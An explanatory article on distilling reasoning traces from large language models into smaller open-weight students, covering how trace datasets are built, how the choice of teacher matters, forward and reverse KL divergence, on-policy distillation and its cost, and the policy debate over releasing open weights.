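# Distilling reasoning traces into smaller open-weight models, and the debate over releasing them after larger models

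## Teacher models, student models and open weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller and cheaper to run. Since early 2025, much of the interest has been in training students on reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that the strongest language models write before they answer. Students trained this way gain much of the teacher's ability in subjects like mathematics and programming. Many developers publish these students for anyone to download, but people disagree about whether they should. Published models are useful to researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own machines, but nobody can take them back. One compromise is to publish a model only after a stronger one has replaced it.

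### Weights, reasoning traces and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next, but in everyday use "the weights" means all the parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting numbers are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough memory can run the model, though some models need a lot of memory. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including the servers around them.

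A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the attempts that score well. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model, says that models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. The extra writing takes time and costs money. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and the customer pays for all of them.

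A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for the Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model works out that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then that 147 = 7 × 21, and it answers 21. Traces make good training material because they show the procedure as well as the answer, and this procedure works for any pair of numbers. On harder problems, a trace also contains restatements of the question, checks, and approaches that the model tries and drops. Customers of closed models don't normally see the original trace. Anthropic returns either nothing or a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI also shows only summaries.

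Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. At each position in a response, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise *p* by minimising the sum of −log *p* over the response. The calculation is the same whether a person or another model wrote the response. If a larger model wrote it, including the reasoning trace, the procedure is trace distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this popular in January 2025 with the small models it published alongside its R1.

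### Two meanings of distillation

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, trace the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues used large models to generate training data for small classifiers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique and gave it its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The easiest way to improve accuracy at the time was to average the predictions of many networks, but that could be too expensive to offer to large numbers of users. Hinton and his colleagues wanted to transfer what those networks had learned into one small network.

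Their starting point was that a classifier's wrong answers are informative. A network that processes a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects something real about which things look alike. An ordinary label contains only the word "BMW" and loses all of that. So Hinton and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the large one's whole set of probabilities, its "soft targets". The informative ones are often too close to zero to affect training, and for that reason they first flattened the distribution with a temperature *T*. If the network's raw score for class *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

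$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If the teacher's scores were 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at a temperature of *T* = 1 would be about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, barely different from a plain label. At *T* = 5 they would be about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the probabilities of the wrong classes would be large enough to influence the student's training. Both networks use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to *T* = 1 afterwards. Where correct labels exist, a second, less heavily weighted term in the loss trains the student to predict them.

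Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it gave to each digit, the smaller network made 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still classified about 87% of the test 3s correctly, although it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Raising one parameter that had made the student predict "3" too rarely increased the figure to 98.6%, but they chose the size of that correction using the test images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

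A language model is also a classifier of a sort, since at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Distillation in the older sense therefore carries over directly. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the loss, leaving temperature aside, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

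where *q* is the teacher's distribution over the next token, *p* is the student's, and *D* measures how far apart they are. The most common choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), which is zero when the two match exactly.

Most people now use "distillation" more loosely. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert gives the everyday sense as training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, so the student receives only text from the teacher. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes an early version for machine translation. The teacher translated the whole training set, and the student trained on one high-probability translation of each sentence as if a human translator had written it.

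The two senses are closely related. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "so" and 30% to "hence" at some point in a sentence, and happens to write "so". Someone who has only the text sees only "so". In the formula above, *q* then puts all its weight on that one token, and the loss becomes −log *p*, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But over many samples, "hence" turns up about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. Lambert expresses this as an identity, in which the average of −log *p* over text sampled from the teacher equals the teacher's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it has to reduce the divergence. With enough text, this moves the student toward the same target as training on the teacher's probabilities. Training on text is less efficient, though, because soft targets carry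 much more information per example, as Hinton and colleagues observed.

Access to the teacher determines which kind of distillation is possible. Customers use a closed model through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text. Matching probabilities would require the teacher's full distribution at every position, over a vocabulary often of a hundred thousand tokens or more. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens, and Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed that option as unsupported for reasoning models in 2025. The usual way of matching probabilities also requires the student and teacher to split text into tokens in the same way. Lambert notes that this is part of why the method thrives within a single developer's model family.

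An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore distil a closed model only in the looser sense, by training on its text, and closed reasoning models omit the reasoning trace from that text. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the terms of most commercial APIs also forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models among its examples. "Open source" is a stricter term, which means that the developer also publishes the training data and code so that others can study and repeat the training. The research institute Ai2 does this with its OLMo models, while Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data for Nemotron. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*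 (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them includes the account of training data that the definition requires.

Open-weight models can still come with conditions. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass a revenue threshold. Lambert says courts have not tested many of these terms.

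A closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5.5, runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. The provider can monitor requests, limit how many a customer sends, and cut off an account. Solaiman and colleagues list these controls as the main safety advantages of closed models. None of them applies to an open-weight model on someone's own hardware. The user can also fine-tune that copy with far less data and computing power than the original training took. The same lack of provider control attracts honest users, who get privacy, no outside limits on use, and a model that doesn't change without notice.

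In practice, the difference in oversight between open and closed models is smaller when the models are very large. Few people own eight H100s, so most who want to use a very large open-weight model rent the hardware or go through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers much as OpenAI can. Distillation weakens that check because people can run the smaller models themselves. Solaiman and colleagues note that an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

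The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this capability lag as the number of days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's score. On 3 December 2026 the figure was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla, which compared the length of task that models can complete, put the lag at about 4.4 months.

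### Three routes to a capable open model

A developer can distil its own large model and publish the student. Because it owns the teacher, it has the complete traces and the probabilities, and if both models belong to one family, they share a tokenizer. *The distillation panic*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic as saying that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Most of those versions stay closed, but the technical work is the same for an open release, and the developer decides what to pass on to the student and when to release it.

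Another developer can train a student on the large model's outputs. This is straightforward and often legal if the teacher is open-weight. In November 2026, the cloud company Together AI used Kimi-K3.1-Pro to improve Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that had been answering in Thai when users asked for Lao. Its paper *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the student reached 93% of the teacher's score on Lao translation. The figure doesn't show how well reasoning transfers, because it covers one narrow skill and Together AI sells the training service it used. Larger projects also use other models as teachers. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied on Chinese open-weight models for much of their later training, and Ai2's Olmo models draw on a mixture of open and closed ones.

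When the teacher is a closed model, its provider's terms of service apply. Interconnects calls this a grey area in which companies have seldom enforced their rules. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil one another, and then, when pressed, said "Partly." It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. A developer might use a GPT model to make training data for a small program that converts PDFs to text, run that program over a huge number of documents, and train a new language model on the result. It is unclear whether the new model is "distilled from GPT", and this ambiguity makes it hard to write a rule about distillation.

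A developer can also publish an old flagship after replacing it, a practice known as delayed open release. xAI did this in August 2025, when it released the weights of Grok 2.5 a few weeks after launching Grok 4. The public gets the full-size model rather than a distilled student, so nothing is lost in transfer, and the developer has had months to see how customers use and misuse it. Anyone with the hardware can then generate complete traces from the published weights and read the model's output probabilities, so a retired flagship can become the teacher for many smaller models that its developer never planned.

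When an ability is available only through a monitored service, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights of a model with that ability. The policy questions are how much this loss of control matters for a given model, and whether releasing the larger model first and the open one later leaves enough time to find the dangers and prepare for them.

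## How reasoning traces are collected and filtered

To build a training set for trace distillation, a developer chooses questions, has the teacher answer each of them several times, checks the answers, discards unreadable or duplicate traces, and adjusts the mix of difficulty and length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this on a large scale for R1, and many later projects copied the method.

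### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

DeepSeek started with questions whose answers it could check. Each mathematics problem had either a definite answer or a reference solution. The programming questions included competition problems, debugging and larger projects. The smaller science and logic sets came from textbooks and websites. Training on test questions inflates a student model's scores, so DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and removed anything that shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark. The company acknowledges that this matching can't catch paraphrased questions.

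The teacher was an unfinished version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning. It answered every question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct responses, a procedure known as rejection sampling. If a teacher solves a problem one time in four, eight attempts will produce two usable traces on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 10%.

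A program can check a mathematics solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, and check code by running it on test cases. Where no simple rule would work, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, judge whether the response was correct, given a reference answer.

The rule-based checks test only the final answer. In one of DeepSeek's published examples, the problem is to find the only positive integer *n* that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric idea, switches to calculus and arrives at √(*n*<sup>4</sup> + 289). After a comment that this "seems too simplified", it goes back over the steps and finally factors 289 to get *n* = 12. A program that checks for 12 accepts the whole trace, including the detours.

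Some correct traces were still hard to read, so DeepSeek removed those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from the data it had used for V3. For some of these, V3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, but simple greetings like "hello" have no trace.

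The paper gives the number of examples and their average length in each subject, and multiplying the two gives the amount of text:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1% |
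| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | 100% |

General questions make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, so over 90% of the tokens a student model trains on are mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek estimates that creating the set cost about $10,000 in chip rental, out of $294,000 for turning its existing base model into R1. It used the examples to train R1 and then to fine-tune six open-weight models from other companies. Four were Alibaba's: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

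### Which questions are worth asking

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the steps of such a recipe one at a time, in more than 1,000 experiments. For each experiment, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

The average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 depending on which of 27 sources of programming questions the team used. Mixing many sources did not help. The top two together gave 41.3, while the top sixteen gave 36.4. Selecting harder questions improved results by about 4% to 6% over choosing at random. To find them, the team had a small model either rate each question's difficulty or answer it, then kept the questions with the highest ratings or the longest answers.

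Good questions are scarce, but a teacher model can answer the same one many times. Training the student on sixteen answers to each of a few questions worked about as well as training it on one answer to each of many, so the team could make a dataset sixteen times larger without finding new questions. Removing duplicate questions had no consistent effect. The team also discarded any question that closely resembled a test question or shared thirteen consecutive tokens with one. In a trial with 3,092 copied or reworded test questions, this filter missed 12, and it wrongly discarded 1.4% of clean questions.

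The final set, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 are in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Each question has sixteen answers, so the set covers only about 75,000 questions. The project has since moved on to training data for agents, with *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026).

### A thousand examples or a million

Two other projects in early 2025 tried to use as few examples as possible. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. Dropping failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could already answer, which left 24,496. To fill most of the final set, they repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question from that field, favouring long traces.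 They stopped at 1,000 questions across 50 fields.

Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. A model trained on 1,000 random examples from the cleaned pool solved 11 and also did somewhat worse on two larger tests, so careful selection probably helped. Training on the whole pool took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and that model solved 16 AIME problems, which is too small a difference to show whether the extra data had any effect.

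In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of candidate problems to 817 training examples. They kept problems that even R1 often got wrong, gathered solutions from people and several models, and chose the solutions that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and checked their own results. The same Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME after training on these examples, compared with 50.2% after training on an earlier OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples.

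Ye and colleagues also tested the effects of solution quality and problem choice separately. Using the same 500 problems, they found that the best-written solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst-written ones. With the style of solution held fixed, replacing 500 easy problems with 500 from past AIME exams raised the score by 16 points, to 51.5%. The model trained on the AIME problems also did best on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems, so its advantage wasn't limited to the exam it had practised for.

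In the most revealing test, Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples. That model, whose original training had included less and poorer mathematics, scored 10.0%. They conclude that a few good traces can bring out knowledge a model already has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. Muennighoff and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own result.

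More data helped smaller students. Guha and colleagues found that on a seven-billion-parameter model, OpenThoughts3 beat both LIMO and an improved version of the s1 set, and scores on many tests were still rising at a million examples. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on their 114,000-example set scored 29.3%, compared with 60.7% for the next model, trained on a million examples, and 69.0% for the last, trained on 1.2 million. The team also improved the questions and changed the teacher between versions, so the gains don't come from dataset size alone.

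Even at 32 billion parameters, the large training sets may have an advantage. DeepSeek's student of that size scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on 800,000 examples, well above the models trained on either small set, though s1's traces came from a different teacher. Small differences between papers mean little, because the same Qwen2.5 model, before fine-tuning, scored 26.7% in Muennighoff's evaluation and 16.5% in Ye's.

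### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Most early projects used R1 as the teacher because it was the strongest open-weight reasoning model. Guha and colleagues compared it with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model about a twentieth of its size. R1 was better on several tests, scoring 73.7% against 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Overall the two were close, with R1 at 65.3 and QwQ at 64.2 on twelve tests. Yet QwQ's traces produced slightly better students. When trained on traces for mathematics questions, QwQ's student averaged 44.2 across the eight tests and R1's averaged 41.6. With traces for programming questions, they averaged 44.2 and 42.3.

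The third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, beat R1 on the 2025 AIME, 68.0% to 60.0%. But a student trained on its mathematics traces averaged only 49.0 on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for R1's student and 71.6 for QwQ's.

A teacher model's size is also a poor guide to how well its traces train a student. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared Qwen3.5-397B with OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120B as teachers. The two were about equally accurate, but gpt-oss-120B's traces were roughly half as long. Across seven combinations of student and training method, its traces gave better results in six and tied in one. An eight-billion-parameter Llama student, for example, reached 75.4% accuracy with gpt-oss-120B's traces and 71.5% with Qwen's. This may be partly because the test cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, and students trained on Qwen's longer traces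 reached that limit more often.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* that the value of traces depends on how well they suit the student. They favoured responses to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one, because the student could learn something from them. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the teacher picks less likely tokens. Traces sampled at 0.6 were uniform and the student learned them quickly, while those sampled at 1.0 were more varied and harder to learn but produced a better student. Training on the 0.6 traces first and then the 1.0 traces worked best.

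With this recipe and 448,000 examples, a four-billion-parameter student scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 69.0% for the larger OpenThoughts3 student. The smaller student also started from a newer Qwen model and had a newer teacher, so the choice of traces accounts for only part of the gap.

### Wrong answers can still teach

DeepSeek discarded every reasoning trace that ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept such traces because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning more than the solutions. When they graded their 1,000 examples, only 53.6% were correct. A trace with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so nearly half of the examples were flawed, yet the model trained on them matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

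Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering out wrong answers helps. They generated twice as many mathematics traces as they needed and reduced them to 31,600, either by having a GPT model verify the answers or by picking at random. The verified set gave an average score of 40.0 and the random one 41.6. For programming, they compared examples that passed automatically written tests with an unfiltered sample of the same size. The unfiltered sample did slightly better, so OpenThoughts3 has no answer check. Filtering may not help because it removes the hardest questions most often, since the teacher gets those wrong.

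Checking answers may help larger students more than smaller ones. On the 114,000-example set, it lowered the average score of a seven-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5.

Damaging the structure of traces hurt the student model far more than wrong answers did. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces with an average length of 11,593 tokens and cut out the passages of self-correction, which they identified by phrases such as "wait" and "but the question". The average length fell to 328 tokens, and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Because the cuts removed 97% of the text, the experiment can't separate the effect of self-correction from the effect of length. Ye's finding that models learn better from well-organised solutions also suggests that structure matters. None of these experiments inserted errors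 into sound traces while leaving everything else unchanged, which would be a cleaner test.

### Shortening the traces

Long traces take a lot of compute to generate and train on. A set of 1.2 million examples with 8,000 tokens each contains 9.6 billion tokens. At the 11,593 tokens per example that Guha and colleagues measured in their sample, it would contain about 14 billion. If half the traces fail the answer check, the teacher has to generate about 19 billion tokens to leave 9.6 billion. The student then trains on the whole set several times. Guha and colleagues used five passes for their largest sets, and five passes over 9.6 billion tokens would be 48 billion tokens of training.

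Leaving out the longest traces is the easiest way to reduce the amount of training text, but it works badly. In the same 12,000-example experiment, dropping every trace over 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 51.4 to 42.3, and dropping those over 2,048 lowered it to 34.2. Some of the loss may come from having fewer examples.

Another way is to keep every example but cut off the end. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, trained students on only the first half of each example and kept about 91% of the full performance on AIME problems, using about half the time and memory. The second half alone was much less useful. They also found that students trained only on the trace did about as well as those trained on everything, because a trace usually restates the question and reaches the answer before the final response. They used only examples under 4,000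 tokens, so it is unclear whether half of a 12,000-token trace would be enough.

Griot and colleagues started with about 283,000 correct traces from each teacher and had a second model rewrite them more briefly, which cut them to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average. Training then used 12% to 30% as many tokens and ran two to eight times faster. The same reduction would shrink the 9.6-billion-token set above to between 1.2 and 2.9 billion tokens.

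Students trained on the original traces were the most accurate in every comparison. With the larger teacher, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 86.6% accuracy when trained on the originals and 83.4% or 81.7% when trained on rewritten versions, depending on which model did the rewriting. Rewriting usually matched or beat cutting the originals off at the same length, especially for small students. Removing the traces entirely was worse still, reaching 78.1% at best.

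The larger saving may come after training. Student models trained on the rewritten traces also generated 3 to 19 times less text when they answered questions. That reduction could justify losing a few points of accuracy for a company that serves a model to many users, or for a person who runs one on a laptop.

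## How the smaller model is trained on the traces

The simplest way to use the traces is to fine-tune the student on them, as DeepSeek did with its six small models. If the developer also has access to the teacher's probabilities, other methods can produce a better student with the same amount of computing. In the most popular of these methods, the student generates text and the teacher scores it.

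### Learning from the teacher's text

Call the question *x* and the tokens of the teacher's response, including its reasoning trace, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>T</sub>*. The student has weights *θ*. At position *t* it reads the question and the teacher's earlier tokens, *y<sub><t</sub>*, and gives the teacher's next token the probability *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y<sub><t</sub>*). The loss for trace distillation is

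$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens given the question. If the student gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their loss terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so most of the loss comes from the token it gave the lowest probability.

Each trace is only one sample of what the teacher might have written, and training on a single sample can move the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so", "hence" and "thus" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Fine-tuning adjusts each token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p* for the token the teacher wrote and −*p* for the others, where *p* is the student's probability for that token.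 If the teacher happened to write "so", the adjustments are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which makes the student more likely to write a word it already overuses. Yan and colleagues call these misleading gradients. Averaged over many samples, the adjustments come to −0.2, +0.2 and 0, which are the teacher's probabilities minus the student's. But even a dataset with sixteen answers to each question rarely has two that share the same first few hundred words, so at most positions the student gets only one noisy adjustment.

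### Forward and reverse divergence

A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can avoid this noise by comparing the two distributions directly. Write *q* for the teacher's distribution over the next token, *p* for the student's, and *v* for a token in the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a different result depending on which model comes first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \qquad\quad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

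The version on the left is the forward divergence and the one on the right is the reverse. With natural logarithms, the three words above give:

| Token | Teacher *q* | Student *p* | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.173 | 0.230 |
| hence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.330 | −0.110 |
| thus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.157 | 0.120 |

The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so its largest term comes from "hence", to which the student assigns too little probability. The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, and its largest term comes from "so", to which the student assigns too much.

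The difference is larger in extreme cases. If the student never wrote "hence" and gave the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, the forward divergence would be infinite, but the reverse would be only 0.365. If instead the teacher never wrote "thus" and gave the words 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while the student gave them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the forward divergence would be 0.109 and the reverse would be infinite. Real models never give a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect.

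Training on the forward divergence therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Training on the reverse divergence, which researchers call mode-seeking, pushes the student away from anything the teacher wouldn't write. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that it does little about good options the student never generates. Mode-seeking can suit a small student that can't reproduce the teacher's whole range, since one good way of solving a problem is more useful than a blend of several, but the student may produce less varied answers.

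### Why a student trained on teacher text drifts

In both trace distillation and the classic form of probability matching, the student always continues the teacher's text during training, but it has to continue its own text when it answers questions afterward. If it makes an algebra mistake in the second line, it must continue from text unlike any it may have seen in training, because the teacher rarely makes that mistake. The next step is then more likely to be wrong too. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias.

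Longer traces make this problem worse. As a rough illustration, suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading the student into unfamiliar text. The student would finish a 500-token answer without this happening 95% of the time, but would finish a 6,094-token trace, the average length for mathematics in DeepSeek's set, only 54% of the time.

Yan and colleagues looked for this drift by having a trained student answer the questions it was trained on, with a limit of 1.5 times the length of the teacher's answer. The student often exceeded the limit, especially when the teacher's answer was long. Because it had already trained on those answers, unfamiliar questions can't explain the result.

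### On-policy distillation, step by step

The remedy is to train the student on text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning already does this, but it usually gives one score for a whole response, so the student finds out that its answer was wrong without finding out where. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed using the teacher's probabilities as feedback on every token instead. In the most common form, the loss is the reverse divergence averaged over the student's own responses:

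$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over questions *x* and over responses *y* that the current student writes. The best-known implementation is in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025. It works like this:

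1. Take a batch of questions.
2. Have the student write a response to each one, and record the log-probability, log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>*), that it gave to each token it chose.
3. Run the teacher once over the finished response to get log *q*(*y<sub>t</sub>*), the log-probability it would have given to the same token in the same place. The teacher writes nothing.
4. Score each token as log *q*(*y<sub>t</sub>*) − log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>*).
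5. Adjust the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
6. Discard the responses and repeat with the updated student.

In the three-word example, the student would score −0.288 for writing "so", +1.099 for "hence" and 0 for "thus". It writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, so its average score is −0.120. This is the negative of the reverse divergence, so raising the average score reduces the divergence.

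In an example from Thinking Machines, a four-billion-parameter Qwen student was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong, since the ice would have melted. A much larger Qwen teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

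The score for a single token is a noisy estimate of the divergence at that position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparing the models over the whole vocabulary instead, or over only the *k* most likely tokens. For a 10,000-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000, the whole-vocabulary version needs a billion of the teacher's probabilities, while *k* = 64 needs 640,000. DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary when it trained its V4 model, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a small document-reading model, reports better results from comparing the most likely tokens than from scoring single tokens.

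A developer can train on the student's text with the forward divergence instead of the reverse. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model whose developers did this, using the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combining all the others into a single extra token.

### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen team has published the most direct comparison. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, started with an eight-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teacher-written responses. They then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions:

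| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written responses only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, in about a tenth of the computing time. Yang and colleagues also argue that it widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But the exam has 30 problems, so the gain is a single problem, as it is on the 2025 exam, and this evidence is much weaker than the evidence on average scores.

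To reproduce the result, Thinking Machines trained the base version of the same Qwen model on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from its fine-tuning runs, the company estimated that trace distillation alone would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%.

| Route from 60% to about 70% | Teacher's computing | Student's computing |
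|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation (projected) | 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations | 8.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute of trace distillation if the traces already exist, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate them. The trace-distillation figures assume that the trend continues, and Thinking Machines sells a training service that offers on-policy distillation. However, the company calculated the compute for a teacher with 32 billion parameters but used one with eight billion, which worked slightly better, so the actual run took less compute than the table suggests.

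Neither comparison includes the computing used to make the teacher, which learned its own reasoning partly through reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, which a student can learn quickly once it has been found. On-policy distillation therefore reduces the computing needed to give later models the same ability, but the first model still requires the search.

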